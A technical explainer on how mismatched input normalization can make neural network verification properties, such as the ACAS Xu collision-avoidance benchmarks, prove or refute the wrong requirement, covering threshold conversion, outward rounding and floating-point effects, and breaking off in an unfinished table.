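# Input normalization mismatches in neural network verification properties

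## What a verifier checks, and why inputs are rescaled

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove statements about every input in some region. Verifiers, the programs that search for these proofs, work with the numbers that the network reads, but engineers write safety requirements in units such as feet, radians or pixel intensities. For example, one requirement for an aircraft collision-avoidance network concerns intruding aircraft at least 55,947.691 feet away. The network takes every distance after 19,791.091 has been subtracted and the result divided by 60,261, so the verifier receives this condition as "input 0 is at least 0.6". If the condition were converted with a wrong constant, the verifier would still return a correct answer to the property it received, but that answer would apply to a different set of aircraft from the one intended. An input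 normalization mismatch is an error of this kind, in which the property that the verifier receives doesn't match the intended requirement.

### Properties and verdicts

A verifier treats a trained network as a fixed function f, with constant weights, that turns m real numbers into n real numbers. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and, in the networks that matter most here, replaces a negative result with zero (ReLU). The function contains no information about what its inputs originally measured, such as whether the first one was a distance.

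A property consists of a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the verification problem as deciding whether

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

Usually P is a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each input, and Q is a handful of linear inequalities. A counterexample is an input x that satisfies P but whose output f(x) violates Q. Verifiers search for a counterexample, so the file they read describes one: an input in the region P whose output satisfies the negation of Q. If no input fits that description, the problem is unsatisfiable ("UNSAT") and the property holds. If some input does ("SAT"), the property fails and the verifier returns that input. Verifiers often run out of time before reaching a verdict. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks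 is NP-complete, so every known method can take a very long time in the worst case.

The property is an implication, so it also holds when no input satisfies P. Such a vacuous proof succeeds for any network.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how the field's annual competition scores verdicts. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong result loses 150 points. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. Since 2026 the counterexample's inputs must satisfy the stated bounds exactly. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance, which enlarged the region, so a property could hold as written and still have a "valid" counterexample just outside its bounds. These rules check a verdict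 against the property file, but they cannot check whether the file matches the requirement behind it, because the file contains only bare numbers.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The requirement about distant intruders comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its decision logic was originally a 2-gigabyte lookup table, which 45 small prototype networks approximate in less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a new verifier on these networks in *Reluplex*, creating what is now the oldest benchmark in the field. They argued for proof over testing because even 1.5 million simulated encounters, the earlier method of certification, leave gaps between the simulated points.

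Seven quantities describe an encounter between the aircraft carrying the system (the "ownship") and an intruder. Two of them determine which of the 45 networks is used: the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which takes nine values from 0 to 100 seconds, and the previous advisory, which takes five. The other five quantities are the network's inputs. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example in the MATLAB documentation, gives their ranges before and after the rescaling that the competition's version of the networks needs.

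| Input | Quantity | Unit | Physical range | Range after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Distance from ownship to intruder | feet | 0 to 60,760 | −0.3284 to 0.6799 |
| 1 | Angle to the intruder, relative to ownship heading | radians | −π to π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 2 | Intruder's heading, relative to ownship heading | radians | −π to π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 3 | Speed of ownship | feet per second | 100 to 1,200 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
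| 4 | Speed of intruder | feet per second | 0 to 1,200 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU nodes in total, and five outputs. Each output is the score of one advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score. Most classifiers choose the highest score instead, so MathWorks multiplies the last layer by −1 in its copies to make standard library functions pick the right advisory. A companion page from MathWorks therefore states the first property as the clear-of-conflict score staying above a threshold, while Katz and colleagues state it as the score staying below one, and each version can be correct for its own file.

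Katz and colleagues defined ten properties, all in physical units. If a row below omits an input, that input may take any value in its range.

| Property | Input region (feet, radians, feet per second) | Required output | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distance ≥ 55,947.691; ownship speed ≥ 1,145; intruder speed ≤ 60 | clear-of-conflict score at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts |
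| 2 | as property 1 | clear of conflict not the highest score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3 | distance 1,500 to 1,800; angle −0.06 to 0.06; heading ≥ 3.10; ownship speed ≥ 980; intruder speed ≥ 960 | clear of conflict not the lowest score | 42 | proved |
| 4 | distance 1,500 to 1,800; angle −0.06 to 0.06; heading 0; ownship speed ≥ 1,000; intruder speed 700 to 800 | clear of conflict not the lowest score | 42 | proved |
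| 5 | distance 250 to 400; angle 0.2 to 0.4; heading within 0.005 of −π; ownship speed 100 to 400; intruder speed 0 to 400 | strong right lowest | 1 | proved |
| 6 | distance 12,000 to 62,000; angle at least 0.7 to either side; heading within 0.005 of −π | clear of conflict lowest | 1 | proved |
| 7 | the whole input range | neither strong turn lowest | 1 | timeout |
| 8 | angle −π to −0.75π; heading −0.1 to 0.1; both speeds 600 to 1,200 | weak left or clear of conflict lowest | 1 | violated |
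| 9 | distance 2,000 to 7,000; angle −0.4 to −0.14; heading within 0.01 of −π; ownship speed 100 to 150; intruder speed 0 to 150 | strong left lowest | 1 | proved |
| 10 | distance 36,000 to 60,760; angle 0.7 to π; heading within 0.01 of −π; ownship speed 900 to 1,200; intruder speed 600 to 1,200 | clear of conflict lowest | 1 | proved |

Property 6 covers distances up to 62,000 feet, somewhat beyond the distance input's range. A verifier accepts that region like any other, since P is only a set of inequalities and need not match the network's training data.

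Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was more serious, because the network disagreed with the lookup table on that input. It confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulation and led them to plan retraining. Comparing a counterexample with the table requires converting it back into an encounter between two aircraft, so a conversion error can invalidate a reported violation as well as a proof.

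The benchmark is still in use. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a version that tests properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. This makes 186 instances, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. In 2017, property 1 alone took more than four and a half days of computing. The 2026 competition kept all 186 instances in its regular track and added two benchmarks derived from ACAS Xu to its extended track. An error in one of these property files would therefore affect the results of many tools.

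### Why the inputs are rescaled

Inputs are rescaled mainly because the physical ranges above differ so much. Distances run to tens of thousands of feet, while an angle never exceeds 3.15 radians. Training changes each weight in small steps, in proportion to how fast the error changes with that weight. For a weight in the first layer, that rate is the input value multiplied by a factor common to all the weights of the same node. In raw units, the weight on a distance of 60,760 feet would therefore move about 19,000 times as far as the weight on an angle of π radians. A step size small enough for the distance weight would barely change the angle weight. After rescaling, all five inputs have similar magnitudes, so one step size suits them all.

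In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) treat rescaling inputs as standard practice, writing that networks "perform best when the input data is normalised". They also note that the rescaled quantities have no units and that a person cannot interpret them directly. An air traffic specialist can judge whether 55,947 feet is a sensible threshold for a distant intruder, but cannot do the same for its rescaled value, 0.6.

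Batch normalization differs from input normalization because it is a layer inside the network, where it rescales the values passing from one layer to the next. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of examples; afterwards it normally uses fixed constants, which are stored in the network file with the weights. The layer is therefore part of f, and a verifier that supports it accounts for it automatically. Several of the competition's image classifiers contain such layers. Input normalization comes before f, often in separate preprocessing code, and a verifier that receives only f has no access to it. A network can have both, and the presence of batch normalization layers in the file does not show whether the file also rescales its inputs.

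### The deployed function and the faithful translation

Let e be the normalizer, which turns physical measurements into network inputs, and u the denormalizer, which turns network outputs back into their original units. The aircraft then runs the composition u∘f∘e, which applies e, then f, then u. Cordeiro and colleagues call e and u the embedding and unembedding functions and allow them to do more than rescale, for instance to resize an image. In ACAS Xu, e rescales five measurements and u restores five scores to the scale used for the limit of 1,500 in property 1.

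Some network files include e as well as f, but the competition's files contain only f. MathWorks uses another version of the same 45 networks that includes the rescaling, so it takes inputs in feet and radians. In that version, the condition "input 0 is at least 0.6" would cover every intruder at least 0.6 feet, or about seven inches, away.

A translation is faithful when a proof about f implies the physical statement about u∘f∘e. Suppose the requirement is that for every physical situation p in a region A, the result u(f(e(p))) satisfies a condition B. The verifier has proved P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)). Two conditions together are enough to carry the proof over:

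- for every p in A, the rescaled input e(p) satisfies P;
- for every output y that satisfies Q, the restored output u(y) satisfies B.

For any p in A, e(p) lies in P by the first condition, so the verifier's proof shows that Q(f(e(p))) holds. The second condition then implies that u(f(e(p))) satisfies B.

Neither condition requires an exact match. P may be larger than the image of A, in which case a successful proof covers more inputs than necessary. If the proof fails, however, the counterexample may lie outside the image of A. Cordeiro and colleagues give a simple example, an input that means "No" or "Yes", encoded as 0 or 1. Checking the two values separately takes a lot of computation when there are many such inputs, so the usual practice is to let the input range over the whole interval from 0 to 1. A proof over the interval covers both 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 corresponds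 to neither answer. Every counterexample corresponds to a physical violation if the converses of the two conditions also hold: each x in P is e(p) for some p in A, and each y that breaks Q gives a u(y) that breaks B. A fixed linear rescaling can satisfy both the conditions and their converses, apart from rounding.

### The three lemmas and the embedding gap

The translation is one step in a longer proof. People rarely care about a network for its own sake; they want to know that the program or vehicle around it is safe. Cordeiro and colleagues write s for that surrounding program, Ψ for the property wanted of the whole, Φ for a property of the wrapped network in physical terms and Ξ for the property of the bare network. The proof then splits into three lemmas:

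1. Ξ(f)
2. for every g: Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u∘g∘e)
3. for every h: Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h))

A verifier proves the first statement. The third contains no neural network and belongs to conventional formal methods, where people typically use a proof assistant, a program that checks a proof as its author builds it. The second is the faithful translation. It quantifies over every network g, so its truth does not depend on the weights, and a proof of it still holds after retraining as long as e and u stay the same.

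A small example from Daggitt and colleagues illustrates all three. Ψ is the requirement that a car stay on a straight road 6 metres wide in a shifting cross-wind, with a position sensor that may be off by 0.25 metres. A network receives the current and previous sensor readings, x₀ and x₁, and returns a change of velocity y. Φ is the requirement that y + 2x₀ − x₁ lies between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. Daggitt and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Agda, by induction over time steps, that any controller satisfying Φ keeps the car on the road. The normalizer maps each reading x from the interval between −4 and 4 metres to (x + 4)/8, and the denormalizer leaves y unchanged. The second lemma is still not trivial, because Φ is stated in metres and the network receives rescaled readings. If z₀ and z₁ are the rescaled readings, the quantity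 to bound is y + 16z₀ − 8z₁ − 4.

For ACAS Xu, the 2017 work gave verdicts on the networks but did not prove the third lemma. Katz and colleagues listed proving that an aircraft following the advisories avoids collisions as future work.

The available tools are usually poorly suited to proving the second lemma. Neural network verifiers cannot handle discrete data or arbitrary computation inside e and u. Proof assistants can, but the user would have to write out Ξ by hand, in meaningless numbers and at a length that grows with the number of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical, checked link between a property in the problem's own terms and the property given to the verifier. They observe that people usually write the specification separately for training, for verification and for the proof about the whole system, and judge informally that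 the three versions agree.

That judgement is easy for ACAS Xu, where the second lemma takes a few subtractions and divisions and some attention to the direction of the inequalities. But a person still has to make it, and this was also true in more ambitious work. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) knew of only one earlier attempt to split the proof for a physical system with a neural controller in this way, and it joined the two halves with pen and paper. Their own formula has two parts, a property of the network and a proof that any controller with that property makes the system safe. It has no separate place for e and u, so the normalizer has to go into either the network or the model of the surrounding software. If someone leaves it out of both, each half can still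 be proved.

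## Converting a physical threshold into a network threshold

The ACAS Xu normalizer subtracts a mean from each measurement and divides the result by a range, so translating a property takes only arithmetic. Write x for the physical measurements, z for the numbers that the network reads, and μ and σ for the means and ranges. Then, for each input i,

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ, or equivalently xᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢzᵢ.

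### Bounds and linear constraints

Suppose a requirement contains the lower bound xᵢ ≥ t. Substituting for xᵢ gives μᵢ + σᵢzᵢ ≥ t, and solving for zᵢ gives

zᵢ ≥ (t − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

A threshold therefore converts in the same way as a measurement, whether it is a lower or an upper bound. Dividing by σᵢ preserves the direction of the inequality because σᵢ is positive, as every ACAS Xu range is; a negative σᵢ would turn lower bounds into upper bounds. An input that the requirement leaves free still needs bounds in the property file, so both ends of its physical range must be converted too.

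Some requirements compare several inputs. A general linear constraint has the form a·x ≤ b, where a·x is the sum of the products aᵢxᵢ. Substituting x = μ + σ∘z, where ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry, gives a·μ + (a∘σ)·z ≤ b, and therefore

(a∘σ)·z ≤ b − a·μ.

Converting a linear constraint on a·x multiplies each coefficient by the range of its input and subtracts the value of a·x at the means from the right-hand side. A bound on a single input is the special case with only one nonzero coefficient.

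Consider the condition that the ownship is at least as fast as the intruder, x₃ ≥ x₄. The ownship's speed has mean 650 and range 1,100, and the intruder's has mean 600 and range 1,200. The condition becomes 650 + 1,100z₃ ≥ 600 + 1,200z₄, or

1,100z₃ − 1,200z₄ ≥ −50.

Comparing the rescaled speeds with z₃ ≥ z₄ gives a different condition from comparing the physical speeds. An ownship at 210 feet per second is faster than an intruder at 150, but their rescaled speeds are −0.4 and −0.375, so z₃ ≥ z₄ excludes the encounter. In physical terms, z₃ ≥ z₄ requires the ownship to be faster by at least (1,200 − x₃)/11 feet per second. This margin is 90 feet per second for an ownship flying at 210 and shrinks to zero at 1,200. A proof that assumes z₃ ≥ z₄ would therefore leave out many of the encounters that the requirement covers.

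The same substitution works for constraints that mix inputs and outputs. If a restored output equals m + r·y, where y is the network's raw output, then a·x + c(m + r·y) ≤ b becomes (a∘σ)·z + c·r·y ≤ b − a·μ − c·m. With μ = −4 and σ = 8 for both sensor readings, m = 0, and r = 1, this gives the rescaled condition already shown for the car on the windy road.

### Property 1 in full

The constants for ACAS Xu come from the headers of the original network files. According to *NNet*, the documentation of the file format, two header lines hold the minimum and maximum of each input. The next two hold the means and ranges, with one value for each input and one extra value for all the outputs. A copy of one ACAS Xu file, which auro.re hosts among the materials for a master's course, has an output mean of 7.5188840201005975 and an output range of 373.94992. Its input constants match those that MathWorks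 lists and those in the code for property 3 in *Examples*, part of the documentation of DNNV, a tool for checking network properties.

The four thresholds of property 1 convert as follows.

| Quantity | Physical condition | Mean | Range | Calculation | Network condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | ≥ 55,947.691 ft | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | 36,156.6 / 60,261 | z₀ ≥ 0.6 |
| Ownship speed | ≥ 1,145 ft/s | 650 | 1,100 | 495 / 1,100 | z₃ ≥ 0.45 |
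| Intruder speed | ≤ 60 ft/s | 600 | 1,200 | −540 / 1,200 | z₄ ≤ −0.45 |
| Clear-of-conflict score | ≤ 1,500 | 7.518884 | 373.94992 | 1,492.481116 / 373.94992 | y₀ ≤ 3.9911256 |

The rescaled ends of the physical ranges supply the remaining bounds, so the whole property is:

if 0.6 ≤ z₀ ≤ 0.6798578, −0.5 ≤ z₁ ≤ 0.5, −0.5 ≤ z₂ ≤ 0.5, 0.45 ≤ z₃ ≤ 0.5 and −0.5 ≤ z₄ ≤ −0.45, then y₀ ≤ 3.9911256.

A verifier searches for a counterexample, so the property file keeps the five input conditions and negates the output condition, which becomes y₀ > 3.9911256.

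The denormalizer converts a raw output to a score by multiplying it by the range and adding the mean. Converting a limit on the score to a limit on the raw output requires the inverse calculation, which subtracts the mean from the limit and then divides by the range.

MathWorks prints the output constants to two decimal places, as 7.52 and 373.95. Those figures give a limit of 3.9911218, which corresponds to a score of 1,499.9986. The rounding is harmless here because it makes the limit slightly stricter, so proving the rounded limit also proves the limit of 1,500.

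The threshold for the same requirement depends on the network file. In MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, the networks take inputs in feet, radians and feet per second, and the clear-of-conflict score must not fall below −1,500. This is still property 1, because these copies of the networks use the original units and reverse the sign of every score. MathWorks proved it for all 45 networks, including the four on which the 2017 attempt timed out.

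### The round numbers behind property 1

A threshold of 55,947.691 feet is precise to about a third of a millimetre, which is strange for a condition that only means "distant". The three input thresholds convert to exactly 0.6, 0.45 and −0.45, which suggests an explanation. Multiplying 0.6 by 60,261 and adding the mean of 19,791.091 gives 55,947.691, so the odd decimals come entirely from the normalization constants.

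Judging from the arithmetic, someone seems to have chosen this region in normalized space and converted it to physical units afterwards. Katz and colleagues define property 1 without explaining the figure, which appears unchanged in the manual for CAISAR, a verification platform with its own specification language. Cordeiro and colleagues write that the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software formulated the benchmark's properties, but don't mention which units the engineers worked in.

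The distance is the strongest evidence. Speeds of 1,145 and 60 feet per second could be ordinary choices, though it would be a coincidence for them to convert to 0.45 and −0.45. Property 2 uses the same input region. In property 3, the speed limits of 980 and 960 both convert to exactly 0.3, but the distances of 1,500 and 1,800 feet become −0.303531 and −0.298553. The later properties mostly use figures that are round in physical units, such as 2,000 feet or 0.4 radians, and convert to long decimals. The score limit in property 1 is also round only in its original units. So if the inference is right, property 1 combines an input region chosen in normalized space with an output limit chosen in the original units.

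An air traffic specialist who reviews the property may assume that somebody chose the boundary in feet for a reason to do with aircraft, when it may only be the normalized value 0.6 converted to feet.

For both speeds, the range constant equals the maximum in the header minus the minimum. For distance, that difference is 60,760, but the constant is 60,261, which is 499 less. The shortest distance in the training data may have been 499 feet, although the header gives the minimum as 0. If so, property 5, which covers distances from 250 to 400 feet, would lie entirely outside the training data. The conversion formula still works there because it uses only the constants.

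### Which output conditions survive rescaling

Property 1 is the only one of the ten that needs the output constants. The other nine compare scores with each other, and ACAS Xu restores every score with the same mean m and range r. For any two outputs i and j,

scoreᵢ − scoreⱼ = (m + r·yᵢ) − (m + r·yⱼ) = r(yᵢ − yⱼ).

Since r is positive, both differences have the same sign, and the advisory with the lowest raw output also has the lowest score. A condition such as "clear of conflict is not the lowest" therefore applies to the raw outputs unchanged. DNNV's code for property 3 relies on this. It converts the input bounds with the means and ranges, then requires only that output 0 is not the smallest, without using any output constants.

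Converting a fixed limit on a score requires both the mean and the range, even when the limit is zero. The condition "the score is at most 0" becomes y ≤ −0.0201 because the mean score is not zero. Converting a required margin between two scores requires only the range, because the mean cancels. A margin of 10 points becomes 10/373.94992, or about 0.0267, between raw outputs.

Rankings stop being safe when each output has its own constants. Then scoreᵢ ≤ scoreⱼ means mᵢ + rᵢyᵢ ≤ mⱼ + rⱼyⱼ, or

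rᵢyᵢ − rⱼyⱼ ≤ mⱼ − mᵢ,

which has the same form as the comparison of the two aircraft speeds. Suppose one output has a range of 100, another has a range of 400, and both have a mean of zero. Raw outputs of 0.5 and 0.2 then stand for scores of 50 and 80, so the order reverses. The NNet format rules this out for ACAS Xu, since its header has room for only one output mean and one output range. Networks that predict several different physical quantities, such as a speed and an angle, usually do need separate constants.

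Multiplying all the scores by the same negative number also reverses their ranking, so "lowest" in the original properties becomes "highest" in the sign-reversed copies from MathWorks. The function that MathWorks uses for its proofs checks only whether one output stays the highest. To prove property 1 with it, the example adds a final layer with two outputs: the sign-reversed clear-of-conflict score plus 1,500, and a constant zero. The first output is higher exactly when the original score is below 1,500. This turns the limit into a ranking, but the added layer still contains the constant. Anyone using the same method on the competition's networks would have to add 3.9911256 instead of 1,500.

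### Rounding the region outward

Most thresholds don't convert as neatly as those of property 1. The 1,500 feet of property 3 becomes −0.303531…, and whoever writes the file has to stop after some number of digits. The computer then rounds again, because binary floating-point numbers can represent only certain values, and even 0.6 isn't one of them. The table shows the gap between neighbouring values near 0.6 and the equivalent distance between aircraft.

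| Representation | Step near 0.6 | Step in feet |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 32-bit floating point | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0036 |
| Four decimal places | 0.0001 | 6.0 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.00049 | 29 |
| 8-bit integer over the whole distance range | 0.0040 | 238 |

For the 32-bit numbers that most networks use, the step is about a millimetre. No radar measures distance that precisely, and an error of this size would not endanger an aircraft. But a proof covers only the region in the file, so a bound rounded the wrong way leaves a strip of the intended region unverified.

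The first condition for a faithful translation is that every physical situation in the requirement falls inside the region P that the verifier checks. This condition determines which way to round. Let t be the exact converted value of a lower bound and t′ the value in the file. All inputs z ≥ t satisfy z ≥ t′ only if t′ ≤ t, so a lower bound must round down. By the same reasoning, an upper bound must round up. This rounding slightly enlarges the region, and a proof over the larger region also covers the intended one.

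Rounding a bound to the nearest value can exclude part of the intended range. MathWorks displays the full distance range to four decimal places, as −0.3284 to 0.6799. The upper bound corresponds to 60,762.5 feet, which is beyond the maximum. The lower bound corresponds to 1.4 feet, so a property file that used it would omit any closer intruders. Rounding outward to −0.3285 would include them. Rounding to the nearest 32-bit number can cause the same problem. For 0.6, that number is about 0.60000002, so a verifier that reads property 1 into 32-bit numbers starts its region 0.0014 feet too far out.

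Output limits have to satisfy the second condition, that the proved statement implies the intended one, so the limit of 3.9911256 should round down. Rounding down to 3.9911 gives a score of 1,499.990, and a proof still establishes property 1. Rounding up to 3.9912 would allow scores up to 1,500.028. Rounding should enlarge input regions but shrink the set of acceptable outputs. Because the property file describes a counterexample, both changes mean that every inequality in it should become looser.

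For a linear constraint, rounding can change the coefficients as well. Suppose the exact constraint is c·z ≤ d and the file contains rounded coefficients c′. If |zᵢ| never exceeds Mᵢ in the region, then

c′·z = c·z + (c′ − c)·z ≤ d + Σ |c′ᵢ − cᵢ|Mᵢ.

The file is safe if its right-hand side is at least this large. Avoiding fractions is often simpler. For example, the comparison of aircraft speeds has whole-number coefficients, 1,100 and −1,200, so it needs no rounding. Dividing it by 1,100 and rounding the intruder's coefficient to 1.0909 would give the constraint z₃ − 1.0909z₄ ≥ −0.0455. A right-hand side of −0.0454 would exclude some valid encounters.

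The original properties round some of their angle limits inward. Katz and colleagues write π as 3.141592, which is about 0.00000065 less than its true value. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 concern an intruder flying in nearly the opposite direction to the ownship, with a relative heading between −3.141592 and 0.005 or 0.01 radians above that. An intruder flying in exactly the opposite direction has a heading of −π, which is just outside this range. The same figure limits the angle to the intruder in properties 6, 7, 8 and 10, where it excludes a sliver directly behind the ownship. At 60,760 feet, that sliver extends about half an inch to either side of the line directly behind the ownship. The header of the network file and the DNNV listing both use 3.141593, which is slightly more than π and is therefore safe. In normalized space, it is simpler to use 0.5, which is the converted value of π and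 which binary numbers represent exactly.

An exactly converted threshold can still exclude a situation it should cover if the deployed normalizer rounds. An ownship speed of exactly 1,145 feet per second rescales to 0.45 in real arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, the subtraction gives exactly 495, but the division returns about 0.44999999, the nearest number the format can represent. A proof for z₃ ≥ 0.45 therefore does not cover this input. The same problem affects the intruder's limit, where a speed of exactly 60 feet per second becomes about −0.44999999, which is above −0.45.

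Running the deployed normalizer on the threshold T and setting the lower bound at or below the result covers every measurement from T upwards. Storing a measurement, subtracting the mean and dividing by a positive range may each round the result, but rounding to the nearest number never reverses the order of two values. A measurement at or above T therefore has a rescaled value at or above that of T, provided the same code computes both. For the ownship's speed, a bound of 0.4499999 is low enough. Code that multiplies by 1/1,100 instead of dividing by 1,100 can round differently, so the check has to use the actual implementation.

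Outward rounding slightly enlarges the input region, so a verifier may find a counterexample in the added strip, where the requirement does not apply. Converting the counterexample back to physical units and testing it against the original inequalities shows whether this has happened. If it has, the result neither proves nor disproves the requirement, and the next step is to repeat the search with more digits.

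### Real-arithmetic proofs and floating-point networks

Correct bounds remove only the rounding errors introduced by the conversion. Most verifiers analyze an ideal network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point numbers and rounds after almost every operation. Cordeiro and colleagues call it well known that guarantees from such verifiers do not hold for floating-point implementations. They cite an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that searches for inputs on which the floating-point network violates a property that a verifier has proved, and work by Zombori and colleagues, who built networks with hidden backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores numerical precision. Conversely, a counterexample for the ideal network may not violate the property in the floating-point network, as researchers found on some of the competition's benchmarks.

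A network's output can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, because each node sums many products and the additions are rounded. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart and the added 1 is rounded away. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, the ONNX file that a verifier reads does not specify the order of additions. Parallel processors can change it between runs, and the software that executes the network may merge layers or switch algorithms for speed. The same file can therefore produce slightly different outputs on different machines, so a proof that accounts for every rounding step on one machine might not apply to another.

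A margin in the property can absorb these differences if they have a known bound. Suppose that, for every input in the region, each output of the running network differs from the ideal output by at most ε. Proving y₀ ≤ 3.9911256 − ε for the ideal network then guarantees y₀ ≤ 3.9911256 for the running one. To guarantee that output i stays below output j, the proof needs a gap of 2ε, since one output may be too high while the other is too low. A ranking therefore needs a margin for rounding even though it needs no constants from the denormalizer. Finding ε is the hard part. An error analysis can allow for every order of addition, but the resulting bound grows with the size of the layers and the weights, and a large ε can make a true property impossible to prove.

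Verifiers can also make rounding errors. Katz and colleagues chose floating-point arithmetic for their 2017 verifier because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of steps. Every 5,000 steps, the program measured its accumulated error and, if it exceeded 0.000001, rebuilt its equations from the original ones. Most of the experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer. An error of 0.000001 in the clear-of-conflict output would change the score by about 0.0004 points, which would matter only if a property held by a very narrow margin. Still, Katz and colleagues acknowledged that the technique "does not guarantee soundness", meaning that the program could in principle claim to have proved a false statement.

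They suggested repeating the final calculation in exact arithmetic or producing a proof that a separate program could check. The verifier Marabou now produces such proofs, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, although its built-in checker also uses floating-point numbers. A second checker for Marabou's proofs, written in the language Imandra, uses exact arithmetic but runs more slowly. Exact checking settles whether the property holds for the ideal network, but the running network still differs from the ideal one.

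Verifying the code that runs would deal with both problems. Cordeiro and colleagues report that general software verifiers have trouble with the size and complexity of neural network code, and that automated testing currently finds more errors but cannot prove that none remain. Integer networks avoid part of the difficulty because integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no value overflows. However, they need verifiers designed for integers, and they can make converting thresholds more important. With an 8-bit distance input, the available values on either side of 55,947.691 feet are about 55,756 and 55,995 feet, so rounding the bound up instead of down would leave out a strip about 47 feet wide.

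## Conversion errors and what they do to the verdict

Rounding moves a threshold by a fraction of a foot, but a wrong constant or a forgotten step can move it by any amount. The two conditions for a faithful translation can be used to test for such errors. The normalizer must map every point of the physical region R into the region R′ in the property file, and the file's output condition must imply the intended one. The normalizer here is the one that runs before the network in deployment, even if the person who wrote the file used different constants.

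It is often easier to apply the test in physical units. Suppose the normalizer uses μ and σ, but someone converts a threshold t with μ′ and σ′. The file then contains (t − μ′)/σ′, which stands for the measurement

t* = μ + σ(t − μ′)/σ′.

If only the mean is wrong, this reduces to t* = t + (μ − μ′), so every threshold shifts by the error in the mean. If only the range is wrong, t* − μ = (σ/σ′)(t − μ), so thresholds move away from the mean if the range is too small and towards it if the range is too large.

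Converting the file's bounds back with the correct constants gives the physical region the verifier actually checks. If the output condition is right, the effect of a conversion error depends on how that region compares with R.

| Region checked | If the verifier reports a proof | If it reports a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Contains all of R | The requirement holds | It may lie outside R |
| Lies inside R but omits part of it | Part of R remains unchecked | It is a real violation |
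| Overlaps R and extends beyond it, but omits part of it | Part of R remains unchecked | It may lie outside R |
| Does not overlap R | All of R remains unchecked | It lies outside R |
| Is empty | The proof is vacuous | This cannot happen |

Errors in the output condition have similar effects. If the condition in the file is weaker than the intended one, a verified network can still violate the intended condition, but every counterexample is a real violation. If it is stricter, a proof still establishes the intended condition, but a counterexample may be acceptable behaviour.

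Omitting part of R is more dangerous than checking inputs outside it, because the omission gives false assurance. Engineers can examine a spurious counterexample and may notice that it describes an impossible encounter, but a proof gives them no specific input to examine, so they have less reason to look for a mistake.

### A braking network

A hypothetical network controls how hard a car brakes. The normalizer converts the distance d to an obstacle, in metres, into z = (d − 50)/100. The network takes z as input and outputs g(z) = max(0, 0.1 − z), where a larger number means harder braking. The output must be at least 0.5 at every distance from 0 to 20 metres.

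In physical units, the output is 0.6 − d/100 for distances up to 60 metres. It equals 0.5 at 10 metres and falls to 0.4 at 20 metres, so the network fails the requirement at every distance above 10 metres. The table shows what a verifier would report after several conversions.

| Conversion | Region in the file | Distances it stands for | Outputs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.5 to −0.3 | 0 to 20 m | 0.4 to 0.6 | violated |
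| Range of 25 instead of 100 | −2 to −1.2 | −150 to −70 m | 1.3 to 2.1 | proved |
| Mean of 60 instead of 50 | −0.6 to −0.4 | −10 to 10 m | 0.5 to 0.7 | proved |
| No conversion | 0 to 20 | 50 to 2,050 m | 0 to 0.1 | violated |
| Upper bound converted, lower bound left at 0 | 0 to −0.3 | none | none | proved |

Dividing by 25 gives a false proof because it makes the obstacle seem closer than it is. The network brakes harder as z decreases, so it easily passes at inputs that represent negative distances. Using the wrong mean causes a smaller error, but still shifts the region just far enough to omit every distance at which the network fails.

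Skipping the conversion happens to give the correct verdict, but the counterexamples lie between 50 and 2,050 metres, where the car has no need to brake hard. Retraining the network to brake at those distances would not fix the failure between 10 and 20 metres.

A conversion error can also make a good network appear to fail. Suppose the requirement covers only distances from 0 to 8 metres, where the output is always at least 0.52. Converting this range with the wrong mean, 40, gives the region −0.4 to −0.32, which corresponds to 10 to 18 metres under the correct constants. A verifier might return z = −0.35, where the output is 0.45. This input is actually 15 metres, which is outside the requirement. Anyone who converted it back with the same wrong mean would get 5 metres, which looks like a violation. Running the deployed normalizer and network at 5 metres would give 0.55 and expose the mistake.

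### The same errors on property 1

Property 1 has three input thresholds and an output limit, so most kinds of conversion error can affect it. Its distance region should run from 55,947.691 to 60,760 feet. Each row below shows one mistake and the resulting region or limit, converted back to physical units.

| Error | What the verifier checks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
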